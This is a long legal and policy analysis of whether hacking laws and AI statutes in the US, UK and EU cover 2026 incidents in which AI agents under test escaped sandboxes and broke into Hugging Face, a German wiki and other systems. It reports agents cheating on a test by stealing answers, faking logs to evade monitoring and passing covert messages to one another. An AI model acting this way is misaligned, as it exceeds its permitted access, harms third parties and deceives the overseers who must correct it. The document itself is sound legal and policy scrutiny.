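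| Intentional access | OpenAI wanted to keep the models in a sandbox, and nobody there is known to have wanted them inside Hugging Face. | Unmet on the public evidence |
| Recklessness about damage | OpenAI had switched off safeguards and left a link to the outside, but it had also tried to contain the models. | Disputed |
| Intent to defraud | The agents were trying to cheat on a test. No human is known to have shared that aim. | Unmet on the public evidence |

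A commercial dispute has already raised the question of who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent acts. In March 2026, a federal court relied on the CFAA to bar Perplexity, an AI search company, from using its browser agent to help people shop on Amazon (Wu, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other company's servers. This reasoning would count against OpenAI, whose agents ran on its own infrastructure with no customer involved. The case offers little guidance on intent, because Perplexity wanted its agent to visit Amazon.

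Ohm's exercise also works less well for some of the other incidents. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) says Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access. An employee told the same thing could honestly have believed the machines he was attacking were practice targets, and a report of what he did would not read like a confession. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, thinks one of the most consequential factual questions may be whether an agent understood that it was acting on real systems.

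### The Morris worm

On 3 August, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how its case differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, called the Hugging Face intrusion the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*.

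A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, began writing one to demonstrate how poor network security was. *United States v. Morris* (1991), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, explains how it worked. The worm could get in through flaws in two common programs, through a feature that let trusted machines skip the password, or by guessing passwords. Morris wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally moved on if the computer reported one. A programmer could have kept the worm out by making a computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one, which turned out to be far too often.

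Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. It multiplied much faster than he had expected, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

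A grand jury indicted Morris in July 1989. A trial jury convicted him, and the court entered judgment on 16 May 1990. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Second Circuit heard his appeal on 4 December 1990 and upheld the conviction on 7 March 1991. Later that year, the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The offence at the time covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. The 1984 version of the offence had stated the mental element before both the access and the harm, but Congress stated it only once when it rewrote the offence in 1986. It therefore did not matter that Morris had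 not meant to crash anything. He also argued that he had merely exceeded the access he was allowed, since he had accounts on several computers on the network. The court replied that he had used the mail program to get into computers where he had no account, not to send mail.

The holding on intent answers Schneier's question. Morris designed his worm to enter other people's computers and deliberately released it, but he misjudged how fast it would multiply. OpenAI designed its test to keep the models away from other people's computers, but it wrongly trusted the sandbox to contain them. The statute did not require intent to cause damage, so Morris's mistake was no defense. It does require intent to gain access, which is what OpenAI was trying to prevent.

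The *Morris* opinion contains a good argument for OpenAI's lawyers. The court explained that Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 because it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The senators had in mind someone who stumbles into another person's files, which is very different from hundreds of agents using stolen credentials, but they did deliberately exclude carelessness. Courts have had few chances to decide how far that exclusion goes. Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, found that defendants' challenges to the mental element of such statutes had almost all concerned damage rather than access, as Morris's did.

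### Recklessness and repetition

Cohen and colleagues at the law firm Ballard Spahr think a prosecutor could still try charging the reckless-damage offence. They point to the disabled safeguards, the restricted link to the outside world, and *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case in which a federal court in Georgia found that a plaintiff had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA after Porsche's remote software update caused unintended damage to a car.

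This theory omits part of the offence, which punishes reckless damage only when it follows intentional access. Porsche meant to access the car it was updating and, like Morris, was wrong only about what would happen next. A prosecutor who proved that OpenAI had been reckless about its sandbox would still have to show that somebody intended the models to enter another company's computers.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was reckless in the criminal sense. Above the Law compares the test to a crash test in which engineers remove the brakes on purpose, and notes that testing models without safeguards is standard in the industry. But the blogger seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting exactly this behaviour. OpenAI can therefore hardly call it unimaginable. Still, predicting that models might try to escape doesn't mean OpenAI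 knew about the flaw in this particular sandbox, which nobody had previously reported.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known its agents might behave like this. He thinks that after the second, third or fourth case, a further one is at a minimum "knowing".

That seems right about recklessness but less convincing about knowledge. At Anthropic's rate of about one break-in per 47,000 test runs, a developer who starts a large series can expect some run to end in a break-in, though any particular run almost certainly won't. Criminal law does not usually treat this kind of statistical knowledge as intent. For example, prosecutors do not charge a construction firm with murder just because it knew that some of its workers would probably die if it built enough bridges.

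The Justice Department's charging policy makes Kajunju's argument harder to use. Federal prosecutors may not charge someone with access "without authorization" unless the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. If the attorneys general and a Reuters report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) are right, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until after the FBI did.

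Google's hacks and the Medicare breach came before the Hugging Face intrusion, so they were not repetitions after a public warning. OpenAI's position depends largely on when it learned of the Medicare breach. If it knew by 9 July, the Hugging Face intrusion was not its first, and it could no longer use the excuse that Kajunju allows the first company.

### Why companies answer for employees and not for software

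A company can form an intention only through people. Federal courts therefore hold it criminally liable when an employee or other representative commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this principle in 1909, in a case about a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates to a customer. A company can be liable even if it forbade the conduct.

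Under this principle, a court attributes the employee's state of mind to the employer. Lawyers call such a representative an "agent", but agents in this body of law have always been human beings or organisations with legal personality, and an AI agent is neither. It cannot commit a crime, so a court has no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

A court could get around this by finding that the models did have intent. They were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face, and Above the Law cites a white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that courts should understand intent functionally rather than metaphysically. A court that agreed would still need a second new rule to transfer the intent from the software to its owner, and judges are reluctant to invent even one in a criminal case.

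Even Ohm's imaginary employee might not be enough to convict OpenAI, because a company is not automatically guilty of a crime its employee commits. The agents stole the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, which spoiled OpenAI's measurement. An employee who did that could look more like he was cheating his employer than serving it. The prosecutor would reply that he was doing his assigned task, getting a high score, by illegal means. The prosecutor probably has the better argument, since courts are generous in finding that an employee acted to benefit the company.

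A more promising approach is to look for a guilty mind among the humans. If an engineer saw the agents leave the sandbox and let them carry on, a prosecutor could argue that from then on the engineer intended the access, and that OpenAI did too. Courts also treat deliberately avoiding finding out as a form of knowledge. No public account describes such a person, but what outsiders know about events inside OpenAI comes largely from the company, and only an investigation with access to internal messages could rule out that such a person exists.

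Congress could solve this problem by changing the law. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act with criminal penalties for developers. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for serious injuries and deaths. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA to cover such hacks would help, because laws like it are supposed to be technology-neutral. But an amendment could be neutral if it punished anyone who recklessly runs software that breaks into other people's computers, whether the software is an AI agent or a worm.

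### The Computer Misuse Act in Britain

British lawyers have raised a similar idea about the UK's hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, a person commits an offence only if they intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intent appears to have been absent. The law firm sees a potential gap in the act and asks whether, and when, it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

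Section 3 of the British act, which Parliament widened in 2006, already makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act while being reckless about whether it will impair a computer. But the person must know that the act is unauthorised. British law therefore has about the same limit as American law. It can punish someone who knowingly intrudes and is reckless about the consequences, but not someone whose recklessness leads to an intrusion nobody wanted.

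Mishcon de Reya attributes the gap partly to the act's age, since Parliament passed it long before anyone contemplated autonomous agents that find and exploit flaws at speed. This is only half convincing, because Parliament passed the act in 1990, after the Morris worm had shown that a program could get out of its author's control. By requiring intent, Parliament chose to forgive some carelessness, as the American Congress had four years earlier. But people can now do through carelessness much more of what previously took a determined hacker.

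An offence of reckless release would have its own drawbacks. Developers run hacking tests to find out how dangerous their models are, and some might test less if they risked prison. A broadly worded offence might also cover the government's own testers at the UK AI Security Institute, since OpenAI's agents misbehaved in the institute's tests too. A negligence standard would go further and could criminalise hobbyists who set up an agent badly.

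### What victims can do

Victims can sue even if no crime was committed. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The victim has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities and does not have to prove intent. OpenAI's ignorance is its best defence to a hacking charge, but it would hurt the company in a negligence claim, because a careful company would presumably have noticed that its agents were out of its control. Ohm also told senators that product-liability claims might be available.

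California's AB 316 prevents a developer or user of AI from defending a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Rutherford, 2026, *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*). The victim still has to prove the rest of its case. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is a common obstacle, and Hugging Face's known losses are mostly the cost of investigation and repair.

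The CFAA also allows civil claims by anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation". Because the claim requires a violation, the victim faces the same problem of intentional access as a prosecutor does. In a case like Hugging Face's, the victim would also need at least $5,000 in losses, could recover only economic damages, and would have to sue within two years. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could base such a claim on recklessness or foreseeability. Foreseeability alone is unlikely to work, because the act expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. Ohm has asked Congress to amend the act so that people can sue developers when their agents carry out attacks.

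Hugging Face had the most obvious grounds to sue but said that it did not want to. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told CNN on 31 July that "this cyberattack is a crime". *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) reports that he also said AI needed more collaboration and that a startup of about 200 people lacked both the legal resources and the will for a court case. The company had instead asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents did and for $100 million of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. Four days later, Delangue said the two companies were having "good conversations". Hugging Face hosts other developers' models, so it also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the biggest of them.

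Some victims may not know they were hacked. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organisations Anthropic's models broke into had not detected the intrusions themselves. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which was not itself hacked, bases its private suit on the claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (complaint quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California avoids the problem of intent in its lawsuit by relying on unfair competition and public nuisance.

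### Legal gap or prosecutors' choice?

A victim's reluctance does not prevent a prosecution, since the government brings criminal cases in its own name. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. The order does not define what is illegal, so the gap in the law remains. But it is hard to argue, given the order, that the Justice Department regarded AI hacking as unimportant.

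Prosecutors have also stretched the CFAA before. Aaron Swartz faced 13 felony counts for downloading large numbers of academic articles that he was entitled to read, and he died before trial. Above the Law argues that if the government could charge Swartz, it could surely charge OpenAI. But Swartz plainly meant to download the articles, and the dispute was about whether he was authorised to. His case shows that prosecutors were willing to take a broad view of authorisation. Condemning the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't require such a view, and Swartz's case doesn't help establish intent.

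Since then the Justice Department has become more cautious. Bailey helped develop the policies that moved it away from prosecuting security researchers who act in good faith. Under the department's charging policy, a case must now serve the department's goals for enforcing the act as well as meet the legal tests. This gives officials discretion, and outsiders cannot see how they use it. Schneier remarked that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. He may well be right, but American prosecutors would have had just as much trouble proving that anyone at the Chinese company intended the attack.

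It is also early, as fewer than five months had passed since the Hugging Face intrusion by early December 2026. The grand jury indicted Morris almost nine months after he released the worm, although his intent to gain access was much easier to prove. On the same timetable, an indictment for the Hugging Face intrusion would come in the spring of 2027 and a trial court's judgment in January 2028.

The legal gap is enough to explain why nobody has charged OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. An essential element of the offense is missing on the public facts, so a prosecutor who brought charges would probably lose. The gap is a much weaker reason not to investigate, because only an investigation could establish whether some employee knew what the agents were doing. Novak wrote in July that there was no indication of a criminal probe, though one could be under way in secret. If a developer ran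 the same kind of test in the same kind of sandbox after July, with warnings from its own staff on file, prosecutors would have much better evidence of what it knew. A decision not to charge would then be harder to attribute to the statute and would depend far more on prosecutors' discretion.

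## Laws written for AI and what they left out

By July 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force for the most advanced AI models, and New York had passed one that had not yet taken effect. None of these laws requires proof that a human meant to break into anything, so OpenAI's best defence against a hacking charge was little use against them. Lawmakers had also considered AI that misbehaves, and the opening findings of California's act mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". But a state official told legislators in August that OpenAI had not been obliged to report the intrusion at Hugging Face.

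### What California's SB 53 makes companies report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it.

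All developers the law covers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company liable to pay it.

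The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
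- evade the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's agents did the second and the third. But nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's known costs were nowhere near $1 billion.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
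2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three plainly don't cover the Hugging Face intrusion. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a July report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, explained that the act requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

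That second reason is doubtful. The exclusion appears only in the fourth definition and covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The act also addresses models in development, since every incident report must state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model.

The fourth definition may therefore fit better than officials assumed. The agents' tampering with logs looks like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. Showing "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off safeguards that protect its released models, so the test showed little about the risk those models pose. A critic would say that a secret attack on a company by several hundred agents does demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

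No court has considered the point. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published their findings on the agents' behaviour only later that month. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion, and left out deception.

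A wider definition would have made little difference to how soon officials heard about Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident 12 days after the intrusion began, so it beat the 15-day deadline whatever day it found out. The definition mattered more for incidents that companies kept quiet. Google's three hacks in May stayed secret until September, as did an episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki. A duty to report such things could have told California about them months earlier, provided the companies themselves knew. (It might not have helped Australia. The act lets the state share reports with the federal government and its own agencies but does not mention foreign governments.)

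The reporting duty would not have led to quick enforcement either. The emergency office has to review each report, but neither California's law nor New York's lets regulators block a model's release or require substantive safeguards, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, which was written before the summer's incidents.

California did have one means of enforcement that did not depend on anyone being hurt. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight, and the attorney general can sue if the company does not follow its framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law in this way when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework,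 but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Companies can weaken this means of enforcement by writing their frameworks vaguely.

### What legislators took out of SB 53

The version of SB 53 that legislators were considering ten weeks before Newsom signed it would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 16 July 2025, that version covered loss of control that caused death, bodily injury or "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. It also covered deceiving the developer, even if the deception did not demonstrate any increase in catastrophic risk. Hugging Face's clean-up costs arguably count as damage under the first definition, and the faked logs fit the second well.

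Legislators had narrowed both definitions by 11 September. A new analysis for that day's hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), lists the changes they made "to address opposition concerns". One limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Another excluded models below the computing threshold, even those made by a company that has passed it. The amendments also removed contractors, such as the testers at Irregular, from the whistleblower protections, so the act did not protect some of the people best placed to raise an alarm in 2026.

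The analysis does not identify which opponent asked for which cut. Business groups and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The advocacy group Encode, a co-sponsor, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED he had worked to produce something "meaningful and impactful" that Newsom would sign. Newsom had vetoed his previous attempt, so Wiener had good reason to think a stronger bill would fail.

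The act counts property damage only if it reaches $1 billion. There is a reasonable argument for a narrow reporting duty, since an office that receives a report of every strange thing a model does may miss the serious ones. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But a much lower minimum, say $100,000 of damage, could also have kept out trivial reports.

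It is hard to call this law lag. The September analysis describes a study in which AI models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program to make it forfeit, a small-scale version of breaking into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Legislators knew about this kind of behaviour and gave up wording that would probably have covered it.

### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further by requiring safety precautions, whereas SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down. The developer also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 before and after the latter was amended in September 2025, using the committee's two analyses and the final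 text.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Any foundation model from a developer that had passed 10²⁶ operations | Only models over 10²⁶ operations |
| Loss of control that damages property | Possible penalty if a model damaged or stole property | Reportable | Reportable only above $1 billion |
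| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who could update the scope | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, so he is hardly neutral, but he is probably right. The bill set penalties for when a model damaged or stole property, and its duties began before training, so they would have applied to OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an order against the company.

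A shutdown switch might not have prevented the intrusion, because a company can't use one until it notices that its agents are out of its control. Audits might have helped more. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argues that they could have led companies to take more precautions against losing control. Audits might also have produced a fuller account of the incident. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. They looked at 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

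In his veto message, quoted in the September analysis, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Eight members of California's congressional delegation had urged him to act against the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the hack that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

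Newsom's first objection has held up fairly well. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lower (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). But the act Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it does not meet his own objection. His demand for evidence illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, because waiting for evidence meant waiting for something to go wrong, which it did less than two years later. Someone who thinks the law lags behind technology could reasonably cite the veto, since Newsom wanted knowledge that nobody had yet. But he could have signed the bill, and he judged that waiting was acceptable.

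SB 53 also lacks a quick way to correct such mistakes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that no company had met the act's thresholds when the legislature passed it, and that it was unclear whether any was complying now. She thought the act left "gaping holes". Legislators expected the definitions to go out of date but chose a slower way of updating them than the earlier draft, which would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. The act only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would then have to pass them.

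### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to help anyone in 2026. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that became final in March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The limit is 24 hours, as in California, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers will report to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

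New York's reporting duty followed the same course as California's. In the version the legislature passed, as described by Mondaq, a safety incident could be any event suggesting that a model might cause critical harm, such as a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the ...". An agent that leaves its sandbox and attacks another company easily fits that definition. The final version largely follows California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that it also has a test of "materially increased catastrophic risk". Andrews, writing for the IAPP in December 2025, attributed the weaker requirements to pressure from the technology industry.

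New York's law had no effect in 2026 because of its start date, but an earlier date might not have changed much. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

### A case the drafters did not foresee

Some of the other break-ins are better evidence that the law has lagged. Guru told the August hearing that Anthropic's model "did not break out of a sandbox". An outside evaluator had left the internet connection open by mistake, and the organisations the model attacked had names very similar to those of the fictional targets in its instructions. Google gave a similar account of Gemini, which guessed passwords that it treated as part of the exercise.

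These models probably did not escape anyone's control, and nothing suggests that they deceived their developers. They did roughly what the testers had asked, but to the wrong people. Even the July 2025 draft of SB 53 might not have covered this, since it required loss of control, deception, stolen weights or catastrophe. New York's original wording has a similar problem, because the testers had requested hacking.

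A rule requiring developers to report when their models enter someone else's computers without permission would have covered all of these cases. Neither of the California analyses mentions such a proposal. Drafters seem to have pictured a model that goes rogue and causes a disaster, and overlooked one that follows instructions but reaches the wrong system. This was an oversight that the legislature could fix by adding one sentence to the law.

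### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is stricter. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, is presumed to carry "systemic risk". The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them.

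Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition has no billion-dollar minimum. Companies that break these duties can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

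These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion ended just under three weeks before that date, which explains the slow response in this case. Lawmakers chose to delay enforcement, however, giving companies a year of obligations without fines.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, left the schedule for the act's duties on general-purpose models unchanged, and the AI Office gained its powers over those models in August as planned. People sometimes blame the package for weakening the act at a bad moment, but the delay applies to the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* explains that the package postpones these rules by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027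 at the earliest. The bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadline, and many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The reporting duty did produce some reports, though perhaps not promptly. In the spring, OpenAI's agents spent two months on the dormant German wiki, writing about 18,000 posts and using them to pass messages to one another. OpenAI's leaders knew about this for weeks before they said anything in public. The company confirmed it on 5 September and has since filed a report with the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived.

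OpenAI has also signed a code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents fits neither category well. OpenAI treated it as misalignment (the agents had pursued something other than what the company wanted) rather than as a security incident. This looks like another gap caused by a lack of foresight.

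### Does the EU act reach models in testing?

The Commission sees no need for new safeguards. In September, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). According to the Commission, providers must manage risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. On that view, it does not matter that OpenAI's research prototype was unreleased.

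Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the EU AI Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company places something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Article 2 gives his view some support because it excludes research, testing and development on models that have not yet reached the market. The act still covers testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase suggests a planned trial, and OpenAI had planned to keep its models in a sandbox.

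Even if the Commission is right about the duties, it may lack a suitable remedy. Since August the AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. That could work for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, but there is nothing to recall when a model has never left the company's own computers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He wants regulators to specify which precautions they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

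Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs more political backing and resources to use them, though he would also like clearer rules and heavier deterrents for irresponsible companies.

The drafters deliberately excluded testing from the act to leave research alone. They assumed that a product can do little harm to the public before its maker releases it, which was reasonable at the time. AI agents have made that assumption false, so this exclusion fits the outdated-law explanation better than anything legislators cut from SB 53.

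In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares reports that, according to the Commission, the act required OpenAI to report the incident and the company failed to do so. If so, the Commission believes at least one of the act's duties covers accidents during testing. A fine would give OpenAI a reason to challenge that view in court, and judges could then settle what the act means.

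## Whether enforcers have the means to act

Benifei thinks the EU's AI Office has enough law but too few resources. The same could be true of American authorities. On this view, officials have laws they could use and want to use, but lack the powers, staff, money, expertise or information to act quickly.

An authority can have most of these means and still be unable to act. The UK AI Security Institute had experts and was running the tests in which OpenAI's agents misbehaved, but it is a testing body and cannot fine anyone. The US Justice Department has more than 100,000 employees and can obtain search warrants, but it first has to know there is something to search for.

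### What officials knew and who told them

As far as the public record shows, no government discovered any of the main incidents by itself, except the two in Britain's own tests. Most of the dates below come from Ortutay's chronology.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From 9 July | 16 July | 7 days | Hugging Face, the victim |
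| OpenAI's responsibility for it | From 9 July | 21 July | 12 days | OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days | Australia's prime minister, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive |
| Google's three hacks | May | 18 September | 110 to 140 days | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |

These delays are measured to the day the public found out, so some officials may have known earlier. The FBI, for example, seems to have had Hugging Face's report before OpenAI's announcement. Even so, the two longest delays are about as long as the time between OpenAI's disclosure and California's lawsuit, so in those cases the companies took up about as much time as the slowest governments did.

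No government had the records of the 141,000 test runs in which Anthropic found its three break-ins, and most of the victims had not noticed anything to report. If Anthropic had not checked the records or had not disclosed what it found, the cases might still be unknown.

Companies can also lack information about their own agents. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI now claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Companies can't report what they haven't noticed, so a regulator that wanted earlier warnings would have to require better monitoring as well as faster reports.

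Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. OpenAI admitted to California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Dempsey cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour across the leading developers. Both figures could be right, because an agent can disobey an instruction in a trivial way without escaping control. But the companies decide what to count, and officials who have only the companies' totals cannot judge whether 80 is a high number.

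Outside evaluators have supplied some of what governments lacked. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but Transluce depended less on the company. Transluce reported the failed attempt to hack the Education Department's civil rights office on the same day that OpenAI published a more reassuring account of its agents' visits to other federal websites. A private lab thus told the public about an attack on a federal website, and it is unclear whether the department had noticed it.

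*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating METR, one of these evaluators, as well as the developers. On the same day, METR's head testified to the Senate about what its researchers had found. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the wider investigation to the Associated Press but declined to say more, so it is unclear whether the agency suspects METR of wrongdoing or only wants its evidence. Agencies often demand documents from third parties who have done nothing wrong. Even so, a small nonprofit might publish less in future if publishing leads to legal bills.

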